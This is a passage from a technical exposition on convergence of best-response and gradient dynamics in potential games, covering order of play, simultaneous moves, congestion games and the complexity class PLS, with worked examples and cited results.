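The rule holds for any number of firms, and it explains why the order matters. In a fixed order, each firm always adjusts to the same predecessor, as if the firms stood in a circle. If outputs vary gradually around the circle, every firm is close to its predecessor and hardly changes its output, even though firms on opposite sides may differ a lot. In a random order, the predecessor can be any firm, so large differences soon shrink.

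A third possibility is to draw a new order for each round, so that every firm still moves once per round. The table compares the three by the number of rounds of $n$ moves needed, in the long run, to reduce the shortfall by 90%. The last two columns use the expected shortfall.

| Firms | Fixed order | New order each round | Random mover each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
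| 100 | 300 | 2.1 | 3.4 |

With three firms, the fixed order is the fastest because no firm moves twice in a row. With 100 firms, it is almost 90 times slower than a random order.

The gap widens when the players' choices interact more strongly. Suppose that $n$ players all receive

$$\Phi(x)=-\tfrac12\Big[(1-\delta)\Big(\sum_ix_i\Big)^2+\delta\sum_ix_i^2\Big],$$

where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. They want their strategies to add up to zero, and each strategy also carries a small cost of its own. With $\delta=1/2$ this is the market's potential up to scale, if we measure outputs from the equilibrium. After a best response by player $i$, the next mover $j$ now goes to $(1-\delta)x_j+\delta x_i$. For small $\delta$, a round of random moves removes a fraction of about $2\delta$ of the shortfall in the long run, and a round in a fixed order removes only about $4\pi^2\delta/n^2$. The fixed order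 is therefore slower by a factor of about $n^2/20$, which is 500 for 100 players.

Ruoyu Sun and Yinyu Ye prove in *Worst-case Complexity of Cyclic Coordinate Descent* that this family of games has a gap of order $n^2$. They also prove that a fixed order can't do worse than this by more than a constant factor in any game with a concave quadratic potential and equal $L_i$. Choosing a different fixed order doesn't help, because the players are interchangeable. Small changes to the payoffs don't help either. In another of their examples, only an unlucky order is slow, and drawing an order at random once and keeping it is enough.

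Drawing a new order each round solves the problem. Ching-pei Lee and Stephen Wright show in *Random Permutations Fix a Worst Case for Cyclic Coordinate Descent* that, for $\delta\le0.4$ and at least ten players, their bound on the expected shortfall is multiplied by $1-2\delta+4\delta^2$ each round, which matches the rate for the random order when $\delta$ is small. This is reassuring because programmers usually reshuffle, while most proofs assume independent draws.

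These examples matter more for proofs than for practice. When Sun and Ye tried dozens of random distributions of quadratic functions, the gap between fixed and random orders was far smaller than $n^2$. The fixed order was slow mainly when the interactions were strong.

### Worst cases beyond quadratic potentials

For general smooth concave potentials, proofs are harder when players move in a fixed order than when the mover is chosen at random. A randomly chosen player's step equals, on average, a fraction of the full gradient. With a fixed order, one player's slope has no such relation to the other players' slopes.

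*On the Worst-Case Analysis of Cyclic Coordinate-Wise Algorithms on Smooth Convex Functions* (Kamri, Hendrickx and Glineur, 2022) searches by computer for the smooth concave potential that leaves the largest shortfall after a given number of moves. A finite list of inequalities between the values and gradients at the visited profiles describes all the candidate potentials, so the search becomes a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

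For two players who alternate gradient steps, the resulting bound is about ten times smaller than the one Beck and Tetruashvili proved. For alternating best responses, the computations suggest that their bound is asymptotically tight. Kamri and colleagues also find that it makes little difference whether $R$ bounds the distance to the maximum throughout play or only at the start, although the usual proofs need the stronger assumption.

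Randomness seems to matter more for accelerated methods. With two players and four moves, the average shortfall under random choices is at most 0.105 in the paper's units, while every fixed sequence has a worst case of at least 0.144. Over longer runs, the fixed order appears to no longer converge at the $1/t^2$ rate.

*On the Worst-Case Analysis of Cyclic Block Coordinate Descent type Algorithms* (Kamri, Glineur and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to any number of players. Its computed upper bound grows in proportion to $n$, whereas Beck and Tetruashvili's grows with $n^3$. The paper also proves a lower bound. After $K$ rounds of individual gradient steps in a fixed order, the worst-case shortfall is at least $n$ times the worst-case shortfall after $nK$ steps in which all players follow their slopes together. The shortfall after $nK$ joint steps can be of order $1/(nK)$, so the lower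 bound is of order $1/K$. In the worst case, a whole round of individual moves therefore achieves about as much as one joint step. The result refutes a better bound that Shi and Liu published in 2017.

### When the potential settles and the players do not

All these rates concern the value of the potential. A small shortfall also puts the players near the maximum $x^*$ if the potential is strongly concave, because then

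$$\|x-x^*\|\le\sqrt{2h(x)/\mu}.$$

After six moves in the market the shortfall was 0.67, so the firms had to be within 1.16 of $(3,3,3)$. The actual distance was 1.01.

If the potential has many maxima, play may not converge to any one of them. Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *Curiosities and counterexamples in smooth convex optimization*, construct an example that we can restate for two players who receive the same payoff. The payoff is smooth and concave, and is maximal at every point of a square with corners at $(\pm\tfrac14,\pm\tfrac14)$. The players start outside the square and take turns making best responses, which are always unique. Player 1 moves from just above ¼ to just below −¼, player 2 does the same, player 1 moves back, and so does player 2. They circle the square forever, coming closer to its corners each time.

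Every move strictly increases the payoff and the shortfall tends to zero, but each move still covers about half a unit. To build the payoff, Bolte and Pauwels draw a sequence of shrinking polygons around the square, each turned 90 degrees from the last. They place one vertex of each polygon where the next best response should land, round off the corners, and fit a smooth function whose contour lines are the resulting curves. The function can have any finite number of continuous derivatives, so extra smoothness would not prevent the circling.

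A proof that the shortfall tends to zero therefore shows that the players eventually reach an ε-equilibrium for every positive ε, but not that their strategies converge. If the players ignore gains below ε, they eventually stop moving. Strong concavity in each player's own strategy would also rule out this example, because a long move would then always bring a substantial gain.

Without concavity, the shortfall itself may stay large. Bolte and Pauwels mention an older example by Michael Powell in which three players take turns. They all receive

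$$\Phi(x)=x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_3x_1-\sum_i\max\{|x_i|-1,\,0\}^2.$$

If $s$ is the sum of the other two players' strategies, a player's best response has the same sign as $s$ and size $1+|s|/2$. From $(-1.08,\,1.04,\,-1.02)$, play approaches a cycle through six corners of the cube $[-1,1]^3$. The gains shrink to zero and the potential tends to −1. But close to each corner, the player who moves after next could gain about 5 by moving immediately. The player before her then changes the sum of the others' strategies to almost zero, which leaves her almost nothing to gain on her turn.

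### Simultaneous best responses

If the three firms start at zero output and all choose their best responses at the same time, each produces 6 units. Each would have earned 36 if the others had stayed at zero, but the price is now 6 below unit cost, so each loses 36. The best response to 12 units from the others is zero, so all three stop producing, and the cycle starts again. The potential is 0 at both $(0,0,0)$ and $(6,6,6)$.

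The change in $\Phi$ equals the mover's gain only when one player moves. Here the three separate gains would add up to 108, while the joint move leaves $\Phi$ unchanged.

The number of firms decides what happens. Let $d_i$ be firm $i$'s distance from its equilibrium output, with a minus sign if it produces too little. As long as all outputs stay positive, simultaneous best responses change $d_i$ to

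$$d_i'=-\tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}d_j.$$

If every firm's output is off from equilibrium by the same amount $d$, every firm is off by $-\tfrac{n-1}{2}d$ in the next round. If the errors $d_i$ add up to zero, each one halves. Any starting set of errors is a sum of these two patterns, so simultaneous play converges from every starting point only if $(n-1)/2<1$, which means $n=2$. With three firms, the common error changes sign each round but keeps its size, and with four or more it grows. If four firms each start at 2.5 units, just above the equilibrium of 2.4, they next produce 2.25 and then 2.625, and the swings widen until all four alternate between 0 and 6 units. Theocharis published this condition on the number of firms in 1960. When the firms move one at a time, play converges for every $n$.

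Finite games have the same problem. The lecture slides *Algorithmic game theory* compare moving in turn with moving simultaneously in a game where a couple choose between football and dancing. He prefers football and she prefers dancing, but both get nothing if they go to different places. Suppose he is at football and she is at dancing. If he moves first, both end up dancing, and if she moves first, both end up at football. If they both switch at once, they miss each other again, and this can repeat forever.

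When the players in a two-player game best-respond simultaneously, player 1 responds to player 2's last strategy, which was itself a response to player 1's strategy two rounds earlier. Simultaneous play therefore consists of two separate, interleaved sequences of alternating best responses. In a finite potential game without ties, every change of strategy within a sequence raises the potential, so each sequence ends at an equilibrium. If both reach the same equilibrium, the players stay there. If one reaches $(a,b')$ and the other $(a',b)$, the players alternate between $(a,b)$ and $(a',b')$, each of which combines player 1's strategy from one equilibrium with player 2's strategy from the other.

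Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, prove that the second outcome, a two-cycle, is almost certain in large random potential games. They draw the potential at each profile independently from a continuous distribution. If both players have enough strategies, play reaches a two-cycle within $\log\varepsilon/\log(3/4)$ rounds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. For a probability of 99%, that is 16 rounds.

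This is plausible because there are usually many equilibria. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) notes that random games where two players receive the same payoff and have $m$ strategies each have $m^2/(2m-1)$ equilibria in pure strategies on average. With 100 strategies each, there are about 50, so two separate sequences rarely reach the same one. If the players in these games take turns instead, they always stop at an equilibrium. When the two players' payoffs are independent, however, even players who take turns often end in a cycle, and the longest cycle has length of order $\sqrt m$.

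The weaving argument no longer applies with three or more players, because each player responds to several others at once. In simulations of random potential games with that many players by Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues, the probability that simultaneous best responses reach an equilibrium approaches one as the number of strategies grows. The same happens without an exact potential if the players' payoffs are highly correlated. Play also settles much faster than under softmax policy gradient, a common gradient-based learning rule, although softmax policy gradient tends to reach equilibria with somewhat higher payoffs.

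There is no proof yet for three or more players, and the finding does not hold for every potential game. It fails in the Cournot market, where all three firms overshoot in the same direction, a kind of pattern that a random potential lacks.

In a finite potential game, inertia is enough to ensure that play reaches an equilibrium even when players can move simultaneously. Suppose that in each round, every player who can gain makes a best response with probability one half and otherwise keeps their current strategy. Until play reaches an equilibrium, each round has a positive probability that only one player moves, so a sequence of single moves leading to an equilibrium also has positive probability. By the argument for weakly acyclic games, play then reaches an equilibrium with probability 1.

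### Shorter steps in the direction of the gradient

When strategies are quantities, players can move at the same time if their steps are short enough. One way is to let every player take a projected step of size $1/L$, using the joint smoothness constant instead of her own. If $d$ is the combined move of all players, the potential rises by at least

$$\frac L2\|d\|^2.$$

The proof is the same as for a single player's projected step, with $L$ in place of $L_i$, and it doesn't require concavity. It carries over because, when the players choose independently, finding each player's nearest strategy separately also finds the nearest profile.

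In the market, $L=4$ and each slope is 12 at zero output, so every firm moves to 3 units, which is the equilibrium. They reach it in one round only because the gradient happens to point in the direction where the potential curves most sharply, and a step of $1/L$ is exactly the right length in that direction.

Simultaneous best responses can fail to raise the potential because together they form a gradient step that is too long. Each firm's best response is a step of size $1/L_i=1/2$, but a joint step is certain to raise the potential only if its size is below $2/L$. With $n$ firms, $L=n+1$, so the condition is $1/2<2/(n+1)$, or $n<3$, as before.

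If the potential is strongly concave, each joint step of size $1/L$ removes at least a fraction $\mu/L$ of the shortfall, by the same proof as for greedy moves. A round of $n$ random moves removes a fraction of about $\mu/L_{\max}$ on average when $\mu/L_{\max}$ is small. Joint steps let all the players move at once, but because $L$ lies between $L_{\max}$ and $nL_{\max}$, the guarantee for each step ranges from about the same as that for a round of random moves to $n$ times weaker.

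### Moving part of the way to a best response

The second repair requires no knowledge of $L$. If $\Phi$ is concave, each player can move a fraction $1/n$ of the way to her best response $b_i$. The new profile is the average of $n$ profiles, in each of which only one player has moved all the way:

$$x'=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(b_i,\,x_{-i}).$$

A concave function of an average is at least the average of its values. If $r_i(x)$ is again the most that player $i$ can gain by deviating alone, this gives

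$$\Phi(x')\ge\frac1n\sum_i\Phi(b_i,x_{-i})=\Phi(x)+\frac1n\sum_ir_i(x).$$

So in one round the potential rises by at least the average of the players' individual gains. Starting from zero output, each firm in the market moves a third of the way to 6, which brings them to $(2,2,2)$. The average individual gain is 36, and the potential rises to 48. In the next round the firms move a third of the way from 2 to 4, and the potential's shortfall from its maximum falls from 6 to 0.67.

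This argument does not require smoothness, and the $b_i$ may be any better responses. If the players use best responses, the potential rises by more than $\varepsilon/n$ in each round where some player can still gain more than $\varepsilon$, so they reach an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium within $nh_0/\varepsilon$ rounds, where $h_0$ is the initial shortfall in the potential.

The guarantee is conservative because the average individual gain equals the expected gain of one randomly chosen player. A round in which everybody moves may therefore achieve no more than a single random move.

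Without concavity, the potential may not rise when players all move part of the way toward their best replies at once. Suppose two players choose numbers between 0 and 1 and both receive $(x_1-x_2)^2$, which is also the potential. At $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, each could gain ¼ by moving to 1 alone. If both go halfway there, both land on ¾ and the potential is still zero.

### Simultaneous learning with mixed strategies

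When players choose probabilities over a list of options, the potential is smooth but usually not concave, so the averaging proof fails, but the gradient proof still works. If some player can still gain more than ε after a joint step, then by the earlier bound for projected steps, that step raised the potential by more than $\varepsilon^2/(8LD^2)$, where $D$ is the largest diameter. The players therefore reach an ε-equilibrium within a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

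Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2022), in *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games*, prove the same rate for a wider family of rules called mirror descent. In each round, a player weighs the current expected payoffs of her options against a penalty for moving away from her present strategy. If the penalty is the squared distance, she takes a projected gradient step. With another standard penalty, based on entropy, she multiplies the probability of each option by a factor that increases with its payoff.

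The players can use different penalties. This partly answers a question Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo left open about what happens when players in a potential game follow different rules.

Anagnostides and colleagues also study optimistic versions, in which players assume that the last round's payoffs will recur. They measure performance by regret, the extra payoff a player would have earned by always playing the single strategy that was best in hindsight. In potential games, these versions keep each player's total regret below a constant, however many rounds they play. The analysis extends to games that nearly have a potential, where play approaches an approximate equilibrium.

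### Joint steps in games that nearly have a potential

For games on intervals, Rokade and colleagues give a formula for how far a game is from having an exact potential. They use the same integral of payoff slopes that produces the potential when the cross-derivatives are equal. If the cross-derivatives differ and no interval is wider than $D$, the result is an α-potential function with

$$\alpha=\frac{D^2}{2}\max_{i,\,x}\sum_j\left|\frac{\partial^2u_i}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}-\frac{\partial^2u_j}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right|.$$

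Suppose each firm in the market produces between 0 and 6 units, and each unit firm 2 sells lowers firm 1's price by 1.02 instead of 1. One pair of cross-derivatives then differs by 0.02, so α is 18 × 0.02 = 0.36. If the firms take turns and ignore gains up to a threshold slightly above 0.36, they stop where no firm can gain more than the threshold. If they take simultaneous gradient steps and ignore small slopes, as described earlier, they eventually reach the set of 0.72-equilibria and stay in it.

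In the theorem for simultaneous steps, the permitted step length shrinks with the square of α. In this example, the theorem covers steps of size up to about 0.00001, compared with 1/4 in the original market. The condition is only sufficient, so longer steps may well work.

The formula is most useful when influence is nearly mutual. In one example by Rokade and colleagues, four friends affect one another with slightly unequal strengths, so there is no exact potential, and the interactions are too strong for the usual convergence theorems to apply. With α at 0.33, a player at the guaranteed 2α-equilibrium could gain at most 0.66 by deviating, a fifth of the highest possible payoff of 3.30. Adding an influential fifth person raises the highest payoff to 12.48 but α only to 0.35, so the maximum gain falls to about 6% of the highest payoff.

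## Finite games with many players

Every improvement path in a finite potential game ends, but it may pass through every profile first. A game with 100 players and two strategies each has $2^{100}$ profiles, or about $10^{30}$. A computer making a billion moves a second would need 40 trillion years to visit them all.

It is easy to construct a game with a path this long. Let three players each choose 0 or 1, and let all of them receive the payoff in this table:

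| Choices | 000 | 001 | 011 | 010 | 110 | 111 | 101 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Each profile differs from the next in one player's choice, so the players can visit all eight and gain 1 with every move. An ordering like this, known as a Gray code, exists for any number of players, so 100 players can make $2^{100}-1$ improving moves in a row. They can also reach the maximum in one move if player 1 switches from 0 to 1 at the start.

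The range of the potential gives a better bound on the number of moves only if the payoffs are small numbers. Suppose 100 guests each choose one of two rooms, each pair of guests has a weight, and each guest wants to minimize the total weight of their pairs with guests in the same room. The total weight of all pairs that share a room is an exact potential. If all weights are 0 or 1, the potential is at most 4,950 and every improving move lowers it by at least 1, so there are at most 4,950 moves. If the weights can be any whole numbers up to $10^{30}$, the same argument gives a bound of about $5\times10^{33}$ moves. *Lexicographic PLS-complete problems* (Scheder and Tantow, 2025) introduces its subject with this contrast, using a problem about dividing a graph in two.

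Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Adding a digit to each weight lengthens the input only slightly but multiplies the bound on the number of moves by ten. So the proof that moves stop does not show that they stop in polynomial time.

### Local search and the class PLS

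David Johnson, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the class PLS, short for polynomial local search, in 1988. In a PLS problem, every solution has a value and a set of neighbours, and the task is to find a local optimum, which is a solution with no better neighbour. The problem must have polynomial-time algorithms to produce a starting solution, to compute the value of any solution, and to find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none (Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking, 2006, *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games*). Each step of the search is therefore fast, but the number of steps may be exponential.

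Finding an equilibrium of a congestion game is a PLS problem. The solutions are the strategy profiles, the neighbours of a profile are those that one player can reach by deviating, and the value is Rosenthal's potential. An algorithm may return any equilibrium and need not find it through improving moves.

A PLS problem is PLS-complete if one can translate every other PLS problem into it in polynomial time, and translate its local optima back. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PLS-complete problem would therefore yield one for every problem in PLS. Nobody knows of such an algorithm, and most researchers doubt one exists.

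PLS-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, the usual standard. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a proof of "yes" can be checked in polynomial time, and coNP contains those for which a proof of "no" can. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) restates the known result that a PLS problem cannot be NP-hard unless NP = coNP, which would be a great surprise. A local optimum always exists, whereas the answer to an NP question may be no.

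### The hardness of congestion games

Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, proved that finding an equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete. Their basic construction can be described as a game in which each player joins the red or the blue team. Certain trios of players have a weight $w$, and if all three members join the same team, each receives a penalty of $w$.

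This becomes a congestion game if each trio has a red resource and a blue one. A player who joins the red team uses the red resource of every trio she belongs to. The cost of using a resource, usually called its delay, is 0 for one or two users and $w$ for three. A resource with three users contributes $0+0+w$ to Rosenthal's potential, so the potential equals the total weight of the trios whose members are all on the same team. An equilibrium is a division into teams in which no single player can reduce this total by switching. Finding such a division, a version of the satisfiability problem in logic, was already known to be PLS-complete.

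The problem remains PLS-complete in symmetric games, where all players have the same strategies. For each player in the original game, Fabrikant and colleagues add a new resource to both of that player's strategies, with zero cost for one user and a very high cost for two. They then let every player choose from all the strategies. In equilibrium each new resource has exactly one user, so one player uses a strategy from each original pair, as in the original game. The problem is also PLS-complete in road networks where drivers have different origins and destinations, but the proof is much longer.

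All three kinds of game include examples in which some starting profiles are exponentially many improving moves from every equilibrium. Every path from these profiles to an equilibrium is long, whereas the players in the Gray code game could avoid the long path. Finding an equilibrium that improving moves can reach from a given profile is also PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

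### Games that are easy to solve

If all drivers in a network have the same origin and destination, Fabrikant and colleagues can find an equilibrium in polynomial time. In their example three drivers travel from S to T, and the delay on each road depends on how many of them use it:

| Road | 1 driver | 2 drivers | 3 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S to X** | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **X to T** | 2 | 3 | 6 |
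| **S to Y** | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| **Y to T** | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| **X to Y** | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The method replaces each road with three parallel lanes that hold one car each. The lanes from S to X have delays of 2, 3 and 5, and lanes on the other roads are assigned delays in the same way. The method then finds the way to send three cars from S to T with the smallest sum of lane delays. This is a minimum-cost flow problem, for which fast algorithms exist. Because delays never fall as drivers join, the best flow fills the lanes with lower delays first, and its sum of lane delays is Rosenthal's potential. The minimum here is 15, with two drivers going through X and one through Y. Each driver going through X takes 6 and would take at least 9 after switching, while the driver going through Y takes 5 and would take at least 7.

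Players can take a long time to reach an equilibrium even when an algorithm can compute one quickly. Ackermann and colleagues show that symmetric network games can have starting profiles from which every sequence of best responses is exponentially long. *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* (2026) shows that the same can happen in problems where each variable interacts with at most two others. A simple calculation gives the best solution to these problems, but from some starting points local search needs exponentially many steps, whichever improvement it makes at each step.

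Ackermann and colleagues also determine which strategy sets guarantee that best responses reach an equilibrium quickly. It is enough that each player's strategies are the bases of a matroid. This covers players who choose one resource from a list, or any five, or a set of links that connects every point of a network without forming a loop. With $n$ players, $m$ resources and at most $r$ resources per strategy, play reaches an equilibrium after at most $n^2mr$ best responses.

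The proof replaces each delay with its position in a list of all the delays that can occur, at most $nm$ of them, sorted from smallest to largest. In a matroid, a best response amounts to exchanging resources one for one, never for a slower one and at least once for a faster one, so it also lowers the mover's cost when delays are measured by position. Rosenthal's potential, calculated from positions, therefore falls by at least 1 with each move. It is a sum of at most $nr$ positions, each at most $nm$, so it starts at $n^2mr$ or less. If 100 players each choose one of ten servers, they make at most 100,000 best responses, even if the delays have 30 digits.

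The argument fails when a player can exchange one resource for two others, because whether the exchange reduces the player's total delay depends on the sizes of the delays and not just on their order. Ackermann and colleagues use such exchanges to build exponentially long sequences of improving deviations. They also show that, once we discard strategies that are never worth using, no condition on the individual strategy sets weaker than the matroid property can rule out such sequences. *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (2024) lists as an open question how hard it is to find an equilibrium when delays never fall with more users and each strategy uses at most two resources.

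### Ignoring small relative gains

For games outside these classes, an obvious remedy is to ignore small gains. The earlier fixed threshold ε is of little use if costs can have 30 digits. Chien and Sinclair, in *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, use a relative threshold instead. A player moves only if she can cut her cost by more than a fraction ε, and play stops at a relative ε-equilibrium, where nobody can. In the earlier example with a narrow and a wide road, a driver could cut her trip from 30 minutes to 25. That saves a sixth, so she would switch if ε were 0.1 but not 0.2.

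Their theorem applies to symmetric congestion games in which delays are whole numbers, never fall with more users, and satisfy the bounded-jump condition

$$c_e(k+1)\le\alpha\,c_e(k)\qquad\text{for every }k\ge1.$$

One more user therefore multiplies a delay by at most $\alpha$. If the player who can make the largest relative saving moves at each step, and no player's cost ever exceeds $C$, play reaches a relative ε-equilibrium after at most

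$$\frac{n\alpha}{\varepsilon}\ln(nC)$$

moves, rounded up.

The main step is the lemma that if player $i$ is the one to move, her current cost is at least $1/\alpha$ times the cost of any other player $j$. Suppose $i$ moves from $x_i$ to $y_i$. Since the game is symmetric, $j$ could have moved to $y_i$ instead. We compare their costs for $y_i$ one resource at a time. If $i$ was already using a resource $e$ with $k$ users, her cost for it stays $c_e(k)$, while $j$ might be an additional user, with cost $c_e(k+1)$, which is at most $\alpha$ times as much. If $i$ was not using it, her cost for it is $c_e(k+1)$, and $j$'s would be no more than that. So $j$'s cost after moving to $y_i$ would be at most $\alpha$ times $i$'s cost after her move.

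Player $i$ moves because nobody can make a larger relative saving. The fraction of her cost that $j$ would still pay after switching to $y_i$ is therefore at least as large as $i$'s fraction. Writing $\mathrm{cost}_i$ and $\mathrm{cost}_i'$ for a player's cost before and after switching to $y_i$, we get

$$\frac{\mathrm{cost}_i'}{\mathrm{cost}_i}\le\frac{\mathrm{cost}_j'}{\mathrm{cost}_j}\le\frac{\alpha\,\mathrm{cost}_i'}{\mathrm{cost}_j},$$

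and hence $\mathrm{cost}_j\le\alpha\,\mathrm{cost}_i$.

The rest is short. Rosenthal's potential is at most the sum of the players' costs, because it charges the users of a resource $c_e(1)$, $c_e(2)$ and so on, while in the game they all pay the last and highest of these. By the lemma,

$$\Phi\le\sum_j\mathrm{cost}_j\le n\alpha\,\mathrm{cost}_i.$$

The mover cuts her cost by more than $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{cost}_i$, and the potential falls by the same amount, which is more than $\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha n}\Phi$. After $t$ moves the potential is therefore below

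$$\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha n}\Big)^t nC\le e^{-\varepsilon t/(\alpha n)}\,nC.$$

Since the potential is a positive whole number, it cannot fall below 1, and solving for $t$ gives the bound.

With 100 players, $\alpha=2$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $C=1{,}000$, the bound is $2{,}000\times\ln(100{,}000)$, or about 23,000 moves. This is only a modest improvement, because the potential starts at 100,000 or less and every improving move lowers it by at least 1, so fewer than 100,000 moves would lead to an exact equilibrium. The theorem matters when costs are large. If $C$ were $10^{30}$, the bound would be about 147,000 moves, while the bound based on the potential falling by at least 1 per move would be $10^{32}$.

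The potential falls by a fixed fraction per move here, as the shortfall did under strong concavity. But this continues only while some player can reduce their own cost by a large enough fraction, so play may stop far above the minimum of the potential.

### Bounded jumps and smoothness

Like smoothness, the bounded-jump condition keeps one player's move from changing the incentives too abruptly. With smoothness, a steep slope guarantees a substantial gain. Bounded jumps limit how much one player's cost can exceed another's for the same strategy, so a player with a high cost cannot remain stuck while others make tiny improvements.

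The bounded-jump condition limits the ratio between successive delays, so it allows very steep delays. A delay that doubles with each extra user satisfies the condition with $\alpha=2$, even though the hundredth user adds about $6\times10^{29}$ to it. A delay of $k^3$ needs $\alpha=8$, because the second user multiplies it by eight. The condition excludes resources whose delay is near zero for one user and very large for two. The construction that makes any congestion game symmetric depends on such resources, so without the condition the theorem would cover all congestion games.

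Chien and Sinclair show that finding an exact equilibrium remains PLS-complete in symmetric games with $\alpha=2$. In the game about teams, they raise the delays from 0 and $w$ to $w$ and $2w$. Both of a player's strategies use the same number of resources with the same weights, so this adds the same delay to both and leaves the equilibria unchanged. They then make the game symmetric by adding resources whose delay only doubles for a second user, but is large enough to keep players from sharing them. The highest value of the potential is now at most three times the lowest, so we can replace $\ln(nC)$ with $\ln3$. With 100 players and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a relative ε-equilibrium is at most about 2,200 moves away, although some starting profiles are exponentially many moves from any exact equilibrium.

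However, raising the delays makes it easier for a profile to be a relative ε-equilibrium. A player who can cut her cost from 10 to 5 saves half. If we add 95 to the cost of every strategy, she saves only 5%, and with $\varepsilon=0.1$ she stays where she is. Chien and Sinclair warn that the approximate equilibria of the altered game may bear little relation to those of the original. Anyone who applies the theorem should therefore check what the costs include. A fixed charge that no player can avoid doesn't affect exact equilibria, but it can make a poor profile count as an approximate equilibrium.

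### Other orders of play

The theorem also holds if the mover is the player with the largest absolute saving, or the one with the highest cost, among those who can cut their cost by more than ε. The players do not even need to coordinate. If everybody gets at least one chance to move in every $T$ steps, in any order, play stops after at most

$$\frac{n(\alpha+1)}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}\ln(nC)$$

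blocks of $T$ steps, rounded up. When 100 players take turns in a fixed order, $T$ is 100, and the earlier numbers give about 38,400 rounds, or 3.8 million chances to move. Players will decline many of these chances.

The proof follows the player with the highest cost at the start of a block. Her cost is then at least $\Phi/n$. Before her turn, it can fall only when other players stop using resources she uses. The first player to leave such a resource had a cost of at least its delay and reduced that cost by more than a fraction ε, so the potential falls by at least ε times any reduction in the waiting player's cost. If she can move on her turn, she lowers the potential by more than ε times her remaining cost. If she cannot, copying another player's strategy would not reduce her cost enough, so every other player's cost must be at least $(1-\varepsilon)/\alpha$ times hers, and their moves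 lower the potential substantially. Either way, the potential falls by at least a fraction $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)/((\alpha+1)n)$ per block until play stops.

Players may also have different thresholds. If the largest relative saving decides who moves, the players with thresholds of ε or more can have a worthwhile move at no more than

$$\frac{n\alpha}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon_{\max})}\ln(nC)$$

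steps in total, where $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the largest threshold. Players who chase every small gain therefore cannot force more tolerant players to keep moving. They can keep them waiting, though. Chien and Sinclair construct a game in which one tolerant player has nothing worthwhile to do until the others have reached an equilibrium among themselves, which takes them exponentially many moves.

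### Approximation without symmetry

The lemma requires symmetry because one player must be able to copy another. In *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria*, Skopalik and Vöcking (2008) show that the theorem fails without symmetry. They construct asymmetric games with bounded jumps in which every sequence of moves from certain profiles to an approximate equilibrium is exponentially long, even if each move must cut the mover's cost by a given factor.

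They also prove that no other method is likely to be fast in general. Call a profile a $\rho$-equilibrium if no player can cut her cost by more than a factor of $\rho$. For example, if $\rho=2$, no player can more than halve her cost. Finding a $\rho$-equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete for every polynomial-time computable $\rho>1$.

Scheder and Tantow give a much shorter proof. They start from a logical formula in which each clause contains at most four variables and clause $j$ has weight $2^j$. Each clause outweighs all the lighter ones combined, so changing one variable is an improvement exactly when it satisfies the heaviest clause it affects. Most of their paper is a proof that finding a local optimum is PLS-complete even with these weights.

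In the corresponding game, each variable is a player who chooses true or false, and each clause is a resource. A player uses the clauses that her choice fails to satisfy. A clause costs its users nothing unless all its variables fail to satisfy it, in which case each pays $(1+\rho)^j$. Raising the weights from $2^j$ to $(1+\rho)^j$ does not change which moves are improvements, but it makes every improvement large. A player who satisfies clause $j$ saves at least $(1+\rho)^j$, while the lesser clauses she may break cost her at most

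$$\sum_{l<j}(1+\rho)^l=\frac{(1+\rho)^j-1}{\rho}.$$

Every improving move therefore cuts the mover's cost by more than a factor of $\rho$. For $\rho=2$, the weights are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and a player who avoids a cost of 27 takes on at most $1+3+9=13$. A $\rho$-equilibrium of this game is therefore an exact local optimum of the formula. The game has only two strategies per player and at most four players per resource, so neither restriction makes approximation easy.

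This is compatible with a result by Orlin, Punnen and Schulz, who can approximate a local optimum of any PLS problem in polynomial time. Their approximation is relative to the potential, not to each player's cost. If the potential is a million and one player can halve her cost from 10 to 5, her move changes the potential by only 0.0005%, so the profile can still be an approximate local optimum.

Approximate equilibria are easier to compute when delays are simple. *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues, 2018) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a $(2+\varepsilon)$-equilibrium when every delay is linear in the number of users, with nonnegative coefficients. For polynomial delays of degree $d$, the approximation factor is $d^{O(d)}$, so the guarantee weakens quickly as $d$ grows.

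The algorithm first calculates the lowest cost each player could achieve if she were the only player, and starts her on the strategy that achieves it. It then sorts the players into blocks by these costs, from highest to lowest. In each phase, players in two neighbouring blocks make best responses. Those in the higher-cost block move only if they can cut their cost by slightly more than a factor of 2, while those in the next block move for almost any relative gain. When no player in either block has such a move, the strategies in the higher-cost block are fixed permanently and the next phase begins.

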